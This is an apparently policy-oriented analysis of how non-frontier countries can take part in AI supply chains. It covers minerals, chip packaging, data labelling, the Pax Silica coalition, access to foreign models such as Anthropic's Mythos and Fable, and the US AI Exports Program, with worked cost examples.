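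A local company learns most from the machines it runs itself. Humain's 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin capacity would hold about 6,000 chips. Its engineers will have to share these among customers, keep thousands of them working together and find out why a job has failed. A frontier developer also needs these skills, but they fall well short of knowing how to design and train a frontier model. Humain may earn more from the 50 megawatts for the American customer but learn less, particularly if the customer runs its own software.

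A host that wants to do more than run equipment would have to negotiate for skills as well as machines. It could ask a tenant to take local engineers into the teams that train its models for a year or two, under the same security checks as its own staff, and to let them work for local companies afterwards. It could also reserve part of the cluster for universities and domestic firms to train smaller models. The Chinese evidence suggests that such terms would help more than a larger shareholding, because skilled workers carried knowledge even between companies with no ownership ties. A tenant will resist if the engineers would see its most valuable methods, so the host may have to accept places in less sensitive work, such as running the cluster or testing models in the local language, or offer cheaper power in exchange for better places.

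## Supplying minerals, components and manufacturing to AI leaders

A country that hosts an AI data centre imports most of what goes into it. Several of the countries that sell those inputs train no frontier models. A supplier's importance depends on its market share and on how long its customers would need to replace it. The market shares below are estimates, mostly for 2024 and 2025, and the chip and memory figures change from year to year.

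| Input | Supplier | Share of world supply | Time needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gallium | China | About 99 per cent | A few years |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | China | About 91 per cent | Many years |
| Silicon wafers | Japan | About half | Several years |
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | All | A decade or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | About 80 per cent | Several years |
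| Most advanced processors | Taiwan | About 90 per cent | Five years or more |
| Ordinary packaging and testing | Malaysia, behind China and Taiwan | About 13 per cent | Two or three years |
| Data labelling | Kenya, India and the Philippines, among others | No reliable figure | Weeks |

### Minerals and refining

China, itself an AI leader, dominates the first stage of the supply chain. The US Geological Survey estimated that China produced 99 per cent of the world's raw gallium in 2024. Gallium is used in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers. Producers extract it from the liquid used to refine bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, so any country with an alumina refinery could make some. Few do, because Chinese output has kept the price low. The American company Alcoa has planned to extract about 100 tonnes a year in Western Australia, with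 support from the American, Japanese and Australian governments. World output was roughly 760 tonnes in 2024, so seven or eight plants of that size could replace China's supply if someone guaranteed them a price.

Rare earths would take longer. Rare-earth magnets drive the cooling fans and hard disks in a data centre, as well as many precise motors in chip factories. According to the International Energy Agency, China mined about 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024 but refined 91 per cent. Much of the difference is ore that other countries mine and send to China. Separating these metals from one another takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps and can leave radioactive waste, and few engineers outside China know how to run the process cheaply. The largest refinery outside China is in Malaysia, where the company Lynas processes Australian ore.

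A country that exports only ore has a weak position even if its deposits are large, because the refiner can buy from another mine. The country becomes harder to replace once it refines the ore at home.

At the next step in the supply chain, two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers, the polished discs on which factories print circuits, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. Customers could turn to makers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, but those companies could not double their output quickly.

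### Lithography, memory and chip fabrication

The Netherlands has the supplier that is hardest to replace, ASML. It is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. ASML spent more than €6 billion and nearly two decades developing them, with mirrors from the German company Zeiss and a light source from an American firm it later bought. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

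The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung together had about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory market in 2025, and the American company Micron had nearly all the rest. The market is hard to enter, even for an experienced memory maker. Samsung, long the world's largest memory company, needed well over a year to meet Nvidia's requirements with one version of its product.

TSMC's factory in Arizona shows roughly how long it takes to move chip fabrication out of Taiwan. The company announced the plant in May 2020 and began volume production at the end of 2024, using a process one generation behind its best in Taiwan. TSMC had its own money, engineers and designs, so a competitor without them would need longer.

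Few countries could copy any of these positions. A country that wants to sell to AI companies within ten years has a better chance in refining, packaging or data labelling.

### Packaging and testing

A packaging plant encloses a finished chip, connects it to the outside and tests it. Malaysia does about 13 per cent of this work worldwide, a large share for a country of 35 million people. But the work is a small part of the industry. Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that packaging and testing accounted for about 6 per cent of the value that the chip industry adds, against roughly half for design. Malaysia's share of that value is therefore less than 1 per cent:

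0.13 × 0.06 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

With a large subsidy, a company can also move ordinary packaging from one host country to another in under three years. Micron announced a packaging and testing plant at Sanand, in the Indian state of Gujarat, in June 2023 and opened it in February 2026. Indian governments agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the $2.75 billion cost.

Advanced packaging of AI chips is concentrated in Taiwan and is much harder to move, and shortages of it have limited how many chips Nvidia could deliver. A country that learned to do it well would find eager customers.

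### Data labelling

Data labelling is the paid work of marking examples so that a model can learn from them. A worker may draw boxes around pedestrians in a photograph, flag violent passages of text, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. The developer then trains the model to reproduce those judgements.

No one publishes reliable national shares of this work, partly because much of it goes through subcontractors and online platforms. Kenya is one of the best-known suppliers. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an American company with staff in Nairobi, $12.50 an hour for labelling abusive text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11 to 16 per cent of the contract price. Sama said the price also covered buildings, benefits, quality checks and managers.

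Kenya is also easy to replace, since the simpler tasks need only a computer, an internet connection and some English. In March 2024 the American company Scale AI closed its labelling platform, Remotasks, to workers in Kenya and told them by email. The Washington Post had reported in 2023 that the platform also had at least 10,000 workers in the Philippines.

### Pax Silica and its members

The United States has tried to bring many of these suppliers into one coalition, Pax Silica, led by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding Declaration on 12 December 2025. The Declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington.

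New members of Pax Silica fill gaps in its supply chain. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is among the members listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Kazakhstan signed in June 2026, and ANKASAM's *From Critical Minerals to Artificial Intelligence* reports that Helberg highlighted its rich mineral reserves. The European Union joined the same week, shortly after proposing a second Chips Act to strengthen its own production, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) notes. The EU evidently wants to work more closely with American suppliers while becoming less dependent on them.

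*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America, also counts Taiwan as a member of the group, along with 24 countries and the EU. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so a coalition for AI supply would be clearly incomplete without it.

The United States works with these suppliers partly to protect its own factories from shortages. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cooperation among the suppliers also gives Washington influence over what Chinese industry can buy.

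### What the three declarations require

The Declaration's most important passage for an excluded country concerns access to AI. Signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology, according to the text attached to the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This commits them only to try, and the text includes no number of chips, date or test of who counts as trusted.

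The Declaration's other commitments are worded just as weakly. Signatories "encourage" partnerships in areas from mineral refining to frontier models. They "intend" to cooperate more closely on security and to act "as appropriate" against dumping and other unfair trade practices. The Declaration sets no deadlines and creates no secretariat or complaints procedure. Two days after Singapore signed it, the country's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called it "non-binding" in the *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

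The coalition's second text, the AI Opportunity Statement, dates from its June 2026 summit and has 35 signatories. A government can sign it without signing the Declaration. Estonia did so and became an observer, according to *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories favour light regulation of AI and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also intend to widen access to computing power and "explore opportunities" to export AI systems together, according to the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A signatory could later pass a strict AI law without breaking a commitment, though this would disappoint its partners.

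The seven founders signed the third text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for deciding what needs protection. The framework covers sensitive technologies, such as components and manufacturing know-how, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and data networks. The signatories proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

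This text comes closest to calling for concrete action, because its signatories want stronger enforcement of national rules that keep sensitive technology from people who should not have it. For India or Qatar, that could mean inspecting more shipments and examining foreign investors more closely. Each government still writes and applies its own laws, however, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the Declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions.

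Signing does not guarantee a country unrestricted access to advanced chips. Singapore was a founding member and signed again in San Francisco, but the remote-access rule that Washington released the next day made it one of five countries with a licence requirement for these chips.

### Whether Pax Silica is mostly a signal

The Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, sees the Declaration mainly as a message to the rest of the world. Its paper *Pax Silica* argues that the Declaration is non-binding and contains no new semiconductor policy. In the institute's view, the Declaration mostly gives a grander name to existing US export controls, industrial subsidies, mining agreements and understandings with the Netherlands and Japan.

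Bean also lists complaints that the initiative is unfocused, centres on American interests, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising the supply chain.

The organisers answer that the coalition now has a way to act on its principles. After the San Francisco meeting, the State Department said the principles had become "a working partnership with a common baseline", Times of Oman reported, and the five working groups are meant to turn them into practical cooperation. Bean offers the better defence that a loose declaration lets Washington make a separate agreement with each partner, suited to that partner's strengths. A treaty among 25 governments would take years and would probably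 promise less.

How good that answer is depends on the projects, and there are few so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of this Congress had approved or the Department had spent. The full sum would cover only about a tenth of the cost of Micron's plant at Sanand, though the organisers hope that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to it.

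Pax Pass, a shipping project in Panama, is further along. It would check cargo electronically, use AI to pick out risky shipments and let approved shippers through customs faster. Bean notes that the same tracking could help catch smuggled AI chips. The United States has committed $50 million, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The State Department invited applications on 12 August 2026 and closed them eight days later, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award. Helberg has also started the Foundry School, a training scheme with Stanford University for engineers and managers from member countries.

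The critics are mostly right for now, but the coalition's lack of legal force matters less than its shortage of contracts. Governments often act on promises that no court could enforce, and the agreements under which the Gulf states received chips were also not treaties. Bean suggested that by its first anniversary in December 2026, the coalition should be able to show investments, long-term orders for minerals, construction sites, or money from Congress. Of these, the orders would most help a mine or refinery outside China, because a guaranteed buyer protects it when Chinese producers cut their prices.

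### India and the Philippines as entrants

India signed the Declaration in February 2026, after the founders. It offered a huge market and, by its government's count, about a fifth of the world's chip designers, most of whom work for foreign companies. It also has the world's third-largest rare earth reserves but mines less than 1 per cent of global output. Helberg said at the signing that supply chains were far too concentrated and that the partners were saying "no to weaponized dependency", according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration we say no to weaponised dependency*.

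The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that many Indians misread Pax Silica as a semiconductor agreement, when the State Department had always described it as an AI initiative that included chips. Indian newspapers presented it as a group of chip-making powers, and some commentators saw a club whose members could control the industry's bottlenecks. If Carnegie is right, India had more reason to expect a role in AI projects than a new chip factory.

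Later events fit the Carnegie view. India joined the San Francisco Declaration, which gives it a say in the working groups, and the State Department plans to include it in the second phase of the Panama project. But Indian subsidies, not Pax Silica, attracted the most visible chip investment in India, Micron's plant, which the company announced two and a half years before the coalition existed.

The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026. It has packaged chips since the 1970s, and electronics make up more than half of its goods exports. It is also the world's second-largest nickel miner and exports most of the ore unrefined. Its main offer was land for an industrial hub of roughly 16 square kilometres on the island of Luzon. Finance Secretary Frederick Go presented membership as a contribution to security and innovation (Philippine Embassy in Washington, *PHILIPPINES JOINS PAX SILICA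 INITIATIVE*, 2026).

Based on Bean's description, Manila can expect the hub to bring chip packaging, mineral refining, logistics and automated factories. Refining its own nickel would be an advance for a country that now sells ore. But Bean found that partnerships with American and multinational companies still had to be finalised. Opposition has also grown at home. Demonstrators gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August, and tens of thousands of people were protesting against the hub when the San Francisco Declaration was signed without the Philippines (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*).

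India has so far gained political standing, while the Philippines has a specific project that might not be built. India also has less to lose, because it has promised no large site to the coalition and foreign companies want its engineers and customers anyway. The Philippines would commit land for decades, so it has more reason to settle who will build what before it hands over the site.

### Four kinds of upgrading

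Upgrading means moving to better-paid or more skilled work in a value chain. John Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz, of the Institute of Development Studies in England, distinguished four kinds in *How Does Insertion in Global Value Chains Affect Upgrading in Industrial Clusters?* (2002). In process upgrading, a company makes the same product more efficiently. In product upgrading, it makes a more sophisticated product. In functional upgrading, it takes on new tasks, such as design or marketing, or gives up its least skilled ones. In chain upgrading, it uses what it has learned to enter another industry, as Taiwanese television makers did when they began building computer monitors.

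| Kind of upgrading | Data labelling | Chip packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Workers correct labels that software has already suggested, and finish more each hour | A plant automates its lines and ruins fewer chips |
| Product | Workers grade medical or legal answers instead of marking cars in photographs | A plant moves from simple chips to packages that combine memory and processors |
| Function | The company writes the labelling instructions, tests models or sells its own data | The plant designs packages and testing programs for its customers |
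| Chain | The company builds a speech-recognition service for local banks | The plant uses its precision skills to make medical sensors |

Humphrey and Schmitz also explained why suppliers often improve their products but don't take on new functions. When a few large buyers set the specifications, they help suppliers improve processes and products because they want better goods at lower prices. They are much less willing to let suppliers take over design, branding or sales, where the buyers make their own money. Shoemakers in Brazil's Sinos Valley faced this problem after they began to supply American buyers. Quality and output rose fast, but few shoemakers developed their own designs and brands, partly because the biggest exporters feared losing their main customers.

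### When suppliers move up

Taiwan and the Philippines started out similarly in chip packaging but later diverged widely. Foreign companies opened packaging plants in Taiwan in the 1960s and in the Philippines in the 1970s. Intel packaged chips in the Philippines from 1974 until it closed its plant in 2009. The plant adopted better machines and handled more complex chips over time, but the parent company continued to make the design and investment decisions. The Philippines still mainly packages and tests chips.

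Taiwan's government pursued more skilled work itself instead of waiting for foreign owners to hand it over. In 1976 it licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to RCA's plants to learn it. In 1987 it helped found TSMC, which made chips to other companies' designs and sold none of its own, so design companies could give it their business without strengthening a competitor. These customers were happy to give up manufacturing, because factories were expensive and many of them preferred to spend their money on design.

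The Philippines could seek functions of that kind for its new hub. Nvidia and its rivals want more advanced packaging and would probably welcome a second source outside Taiwan. Test engineering and package design are plausible next steps, since neither threatens a chip designer's main business. If the hub competes only on cheap land and wages, its tenants could close their plants when they find a better place, as Intel could with its old one. Before tenants build, Manila would do best to negotiate for training and local purchases, as with data centres.

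Data-labelling firms find it harder to move into better-paid work. Developers now want doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge difficult answers, and the American recruiting company Mercor said in 2025 that it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average, over 40 times the best wage in the Kenyan contract. But much of that work goes to professionals in rich countries, and basic labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars, does not qualify a worker for it. India and the Philippines have many trained nurses, doctors and programmers who could compete for it, though the gain would go to people who already had a profession.

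Buyers also resist functional upgrading in labelling. Labelling instructions reveal what a developer wants its next model to do, so developers prefer to write them in-house. Models are also producing more of the simple labels, which removes entry-level jobs that might have helped a local firm grow.

Some labelling firms are harder to replace because their work requires a local language. A developer can't replace a fluent Swahili speaker in Nairobi with a worker in Manila. If its contracts let it keep the rights, a Kenyan company that collects and checks Swahili speech could sell the data to several buyers or use it to adapt an open-weight model for Kenyan hospitals and banks. The Swahili market is small compared with the English one, which limits the company's income but also makes a large American competitor less likely.

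## Access to foreign models and packaged AI systems

A Kenyan company that wants to build a speech service for hospitals will almost certainly start from a model trained abroad. It can pay for remote access to a model, license a copy that runs inside Kenya, or download an open-weight model and run it on machines it chooses.

### Renting, licensing or downloading a model

With remote access, the model runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud company. The customer's software sends text over the internet and receives an answer, and the developer charges by the token, a unit of text slightly shorter than an average English word. The customer needs no AI chips and can use new versions as soon as they go on sale. But the customer's data goes to outside machines, which rules out remote access for users whose records must stay in the country. For its most restricted models, Anthropic keeps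 data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A licensed copy of a foreign model runs in a data centre in the customer's country, sometimes with no connection to the internet. Google has sold its Gemini models this way since 2025, and Singaporean government agencies were among the early customers. IFP, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, recommends combining local data centres with confidential computing, a hardware technique that protects data while a chip processes it. The customer gets more privacy but must pay for a licence, machines and staff.

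An open-weight model is often free, but running a large one is expensive. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 chips. Operators would normally use 16, which cost about $420,000 a year to rent at $3 an hour each. Smaller models can run on one chip or even a good laptop.

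| | Remote access | Licensed local copy | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Best models on general sale | Close to the best, sometimes an older version | Usually some months behind |
| Cost | A price per token | Licence, machines and staff | Machines and staff |
| Data | Goes to the supplier's servers | Stays in the country | Stays wherever the user runs the model |
| Freedom to adapt | Instructions, plus whatever retraining the supplier offers | Whatever the contract allows | Full retraining, within the terms of the licence |
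| Who can end access | The supplier or its government, within hours | The supplier, by ending updates or refusing to renew | Nobody can recall the copy, but new versions may stop |

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, this is also a fair estimate of the gap between open and closed models. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) also finds that open models consistently catch up "within months".

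How much a delay of a few months matters depends on the task. In Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with the preceding version, Fable 5.1, the score on a test of operating a computer rose only from 83.5 to 89.3 per cent, but the score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, rose from 17.9 to 41.3 per cent. A user still on Fable 5.1 would hardly notice the difference in computer tasks but would get less than half as many freelance projects done. Translation and answering routine questions from the public are probably closer to the computer tasks.

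The gap may also widen. Späth points out that its future depends on a contest between companies that want to protect their best models and others that try to reproduce them at lower cost. Chinese developers, too, could stop publishing their models' parameters, leaving users with copies that slowly go out of date.

### Who obtained Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but did not sell access to anyone outside the project.

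The first partners given access to Anthropic's Mythos model were American, apart from a handful in Europe, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. Foreign institutions then had to request access. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access within a week, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported. Japan's three largest banks were due to get access in May. On 28 May, European Commission officials were travelling to San Francisco to request access for the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

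The White House also had a say in who could use Anthropic's Mythos. When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access, the White House objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Claude Mythos. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) lists fourteen of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The new users included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. Sources quoted by Asia Insurance Post said that fewer than ten Indian organisations had access.

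The list contains no country in Africa, Latin America, the Gulf or South-East Asia, though it may be incomplete. The selection criteria partly explain this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Few countries have that many people, so a national water company or tax office would rarely qualify.

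Excluded countries still benefit indirectly, because the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and many partners supply software used worldwide. A bank in Nairobi that installs a repaired version of this software is safer without having used Mythos. But nobody has used the model to check the software that only Kenya uses. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so there may be little time to secure that software.

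### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June, ten days after the expansion, the American government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two newer models. These were Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and Fable 5, a version of the same model with safeguards that was on general sale. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

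The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity work. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advised companies to look for every internal tool and customer service that might be using the two models, including through an intermediary. Companies could move that work to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, but might first have to check its answers and their promises to customers.

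The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations.

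Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for less than three weeks, and customers had a substitute, but the political effect was larger. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) expected many allies to welcome the reversal, since such models help people defend computer systems everywhere, but called the American approach volatile.

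Access has since become wider and cheaper. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 per cent less than the Preview. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, which is the same model with safeguards. The two score 74.6 and 75.3 per cent on one test of scientific research, so the restriction now matters mainly to people who work on cybersecurity or biology.

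### What a full-stack package must contain

The United States restricts some models but has been trying to sell more of the others. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program so that other countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology. The Commerce Department was supposed to invite proposals by 21 October, but it first asked industry for comments and did not invite proposals until 1 April 2026.

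The US Department of Commerce's call for proposals required companies to form a consortium led by an American "anchor member" and offer a full-stack package with five layers: hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips and cloud services; data pipelines and labelling; AI models; cybersecurity; and applications for a field such as health or farming (full rules in Federal Register, 2026). The department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the possible benefits of designation, which include diplomatic support, priority in export-control matters and help in finding federal finance. Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a contract.

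At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from American manufacturing, and Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. No consortium member, subcontractor or local partner may be Chinese or Chinese-controlled, and no package may contain a Chinese open-weight model. The ban on Chinese models applies to what the consortium sells. The buyer's contract determines whether it can later install Alibaba's Qwen on the same machines.

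The American AI Exports Program is also open to foreign companies. A Brazilian firm, for example, could be the main supplier of data services, security or applications in a package for any country. To be the main supplier of hardware or provide the model, it would need an exemption as a "National Champion Enterprise", which applies only in its home market. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, gives the example of the French developer Mistral, which could provide the model in a package for France.

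Companies in the buying country can also act as local implementation partners, which install systems, train staff and maintain equipment, although one rule limits their share of this work. A consortium may use an open-weight model from a non-Chinese foreign developer, but if that developer isn't American-owned, an American-owned company must do the deployment, retraining and support. Local firms therefore can't take on the job of adapting these open models, which is the part of the work they could most easily do.

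### From 78 applications to 33 designations

The Department had 78 applications when the call closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials told Politico they had expected far more, according to GPPi. The Department had planned to finish its first check of each proposal within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, so even the last applicants could have expected an answer by about 19 September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November.

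Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). American commercial diplomats will now present the consortia's packages to foreign buyers as a set of options. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes Salesforce's package, which includes its own cloud system on American infrastructure, data management by Informatica, and software agents that run on Salesforce's or other companies' models. Nearly everything a foreign ministry bought in this package would come from one American group.

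A second route opened on 30 November for consortia pursuing a specific deal. According to the US Department of Commerce, these consortia need to cover only the layers that the deal requires. That will suit a country that already has a data centre and wants only a model and a few applications. Buyers of the standing packages can also take only some of the layers.

| Stage | What had happened by early December 2026 |
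|---|---|
| Applications | 78 consortia applied |
| Designations | 33 consortia, under 19 lead companies |
| Finance | The Export-Import Bank had started a scheme called ExportAI, with no publicly known loan |
| Contracts | None publicly known to have come from a designation |
| Delivered systems | None publicly known |

Pillsbury, a law firm, dates ExportAI to 21 May 2026. Three weeks is too short to expect deliveries, so the empty rows are weak evidence about the programme's prospects. Money may be a lasting problem, though. IFP estimates that the two most likely lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation, together have about $305 billion for the next six years. That has to cover all their work, including roads, power stations and mines, and it is less than half of what the big American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone.

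Demand is uncertain too. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a data centre in Kenya that would eventually reach 1 gigawatt, roughly two-fifths of the country's peak electricity demand. IFP says the project has reportedly stalled and recommends smaller packages for markets like Kenya.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The Salesforce designation illustrates the risk, since the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A sale in a country where American companies are weak would be a better test. IFP suggests Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

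Yet the Department released the remote-access rule on the day it designated the consortia. Under the rule, an Indonesian or Brazilian government must wait for a licence to buy its own advanced chips, but American companies that would rent it computing power are exempt. Whether or not the Department intended this, the two policies together favour American-run cloud services over local ownership.

### What China offers

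China has no equivalent menu, but Chinese companies and agencies offer most of the same parts separately. The most successful are open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. GPPi describes recent Chinese releases as close to the technological frontier and widely adopted. A downloaded model does not send users' data to China unless someone builds software that does so, but its answers on Taiwan or the Communist Party may follow Chinese censorship.

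Alibaba and Huawei also sell cloud services abroad. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt in 2024 and introduced an Arabic-language model there. Customers that use a Chinese model through a Chinese cloud are renting it, and depend on the supplier much as they would on an American one.

Hardware is the weakest part of China's offer, because Chinese customers want most of Huawei's limited output. Buyers also face legal risk, since the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend processors but withdrew the statement within about a day. IFP still expects China to compete in smaller markets by bundling modest numbers of chips with other equipment. Huawei already supplies telephone networks in much of Africa, so it wouldn't need to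 find new customers there.

China promised in 2024 to hold ten AI training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. It has also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Training officials costs little and creates goodwill, but it doesn't give their countries computing power.

An excluded country can combine the two offers, for instance by running Qwen on Nvidia chips.

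### From Llama to an Indonesian assistant

Sahabat-AI, a family of models for Indonesian and regional languages such as Javanese, shows how a foreign model becomes a local service. Meta released Llama 3 as an open-weight model in April 2024. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, retrained it on South-East Asian text and published the result as SEA-LION. GoTo, an Indonesian company that runs ride-hailing and payment apps, and the telephone company Indosat then trained one version of SEA-LION on about 50 billion more tokens. They released Sahabat-AI in November 2024 and added a public chat service in 2025.

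The last round of training took surprisingly little computing. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 50 billion = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

An H100 running at 40 per cent efficiency would need about 69 days for this, so 69 of them could do it in a day. At $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $5,000. Collecting good Javanese text and paying engineers must have cost far more, and most of that money could stay in the region.

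Meta earned no licence fee from this, but Nvidia had sold the chips. A joint company of Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison also owned about two-thirds of Indosat, so part of the profit on the "national" model would leave Indonesia.

The companies publish no separate accounts for Sahabat-AI, so an invented contract has to show the flows. Suppose a ministry pays a local firm $1 million a year to answer 10 million questions from citizens, and each takes 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. If the firm rents a closed model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the price of Mythos 5.2 and so near the top of the market, each question costs:

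3,000 × $0.000008 + 500 × $0.00004 = $0.044

The developer abroad would receive $440,000 a year. The firm could instead run a small open-weight model on eight rented H100s for about $210,000 a year, and those chips should handle the load. If a local cloud company owns the chips, perhaps a third of that rent pays for imported hardware, roughly the same share as in the example of Humain's data centre at the same hourly price.

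| | Closed model, remote access | Open-weight model, foreign cloud | Open-weight model, local cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes abroad | $440,000 | Up to $210,000 | About $70,000 |
| Stays for wages, power, tax and profit | $560,000 | At least $790,000 | About $930,000 |

The local firm keeps more than half of the money in every case, as long as it holds the contract. If the ministry buys the service from a foreign consortium and the local firm only installs it, the consortium could easily get more than half.

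The option that keeps the most money in the country may not provide the best service. Suppose each question the model gets wrong leads to a phone call that costs the ministry $1. The open-weight model on a foreign cloud saves $230,000, but that saving disappears if it gets 230,000 more questions wrong a year, or 2.3 per cent of the total. A developer may also sell a smaller closed model that is good enough at a much lower price. The firm would have to test both in the local language before choosing.

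### Lock-in and the cost of building alone

A customer becomes locked in gradually. Its programmers write software around one supplier's interface, its staff learn that supplier's tools, and its records are stored in that supplier's formats. Leaving costs more each year. American advocates of exports see this as an advantage. IFP recommends cloud services partly because subscriptions "align commercial success with long-term dependence on American infrastructure", and because the operator can revoke access. It also acknowledges that most countries want American technology without the dependency.

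GPPi fears that Washington could use the programme to make restricted technology available only to countries that buy American products at every layer. The rules don't require that, but a government could reasonably worry about it because the June 2026 order that switched off Fable 5 came without warning and gave no details of the security concern.

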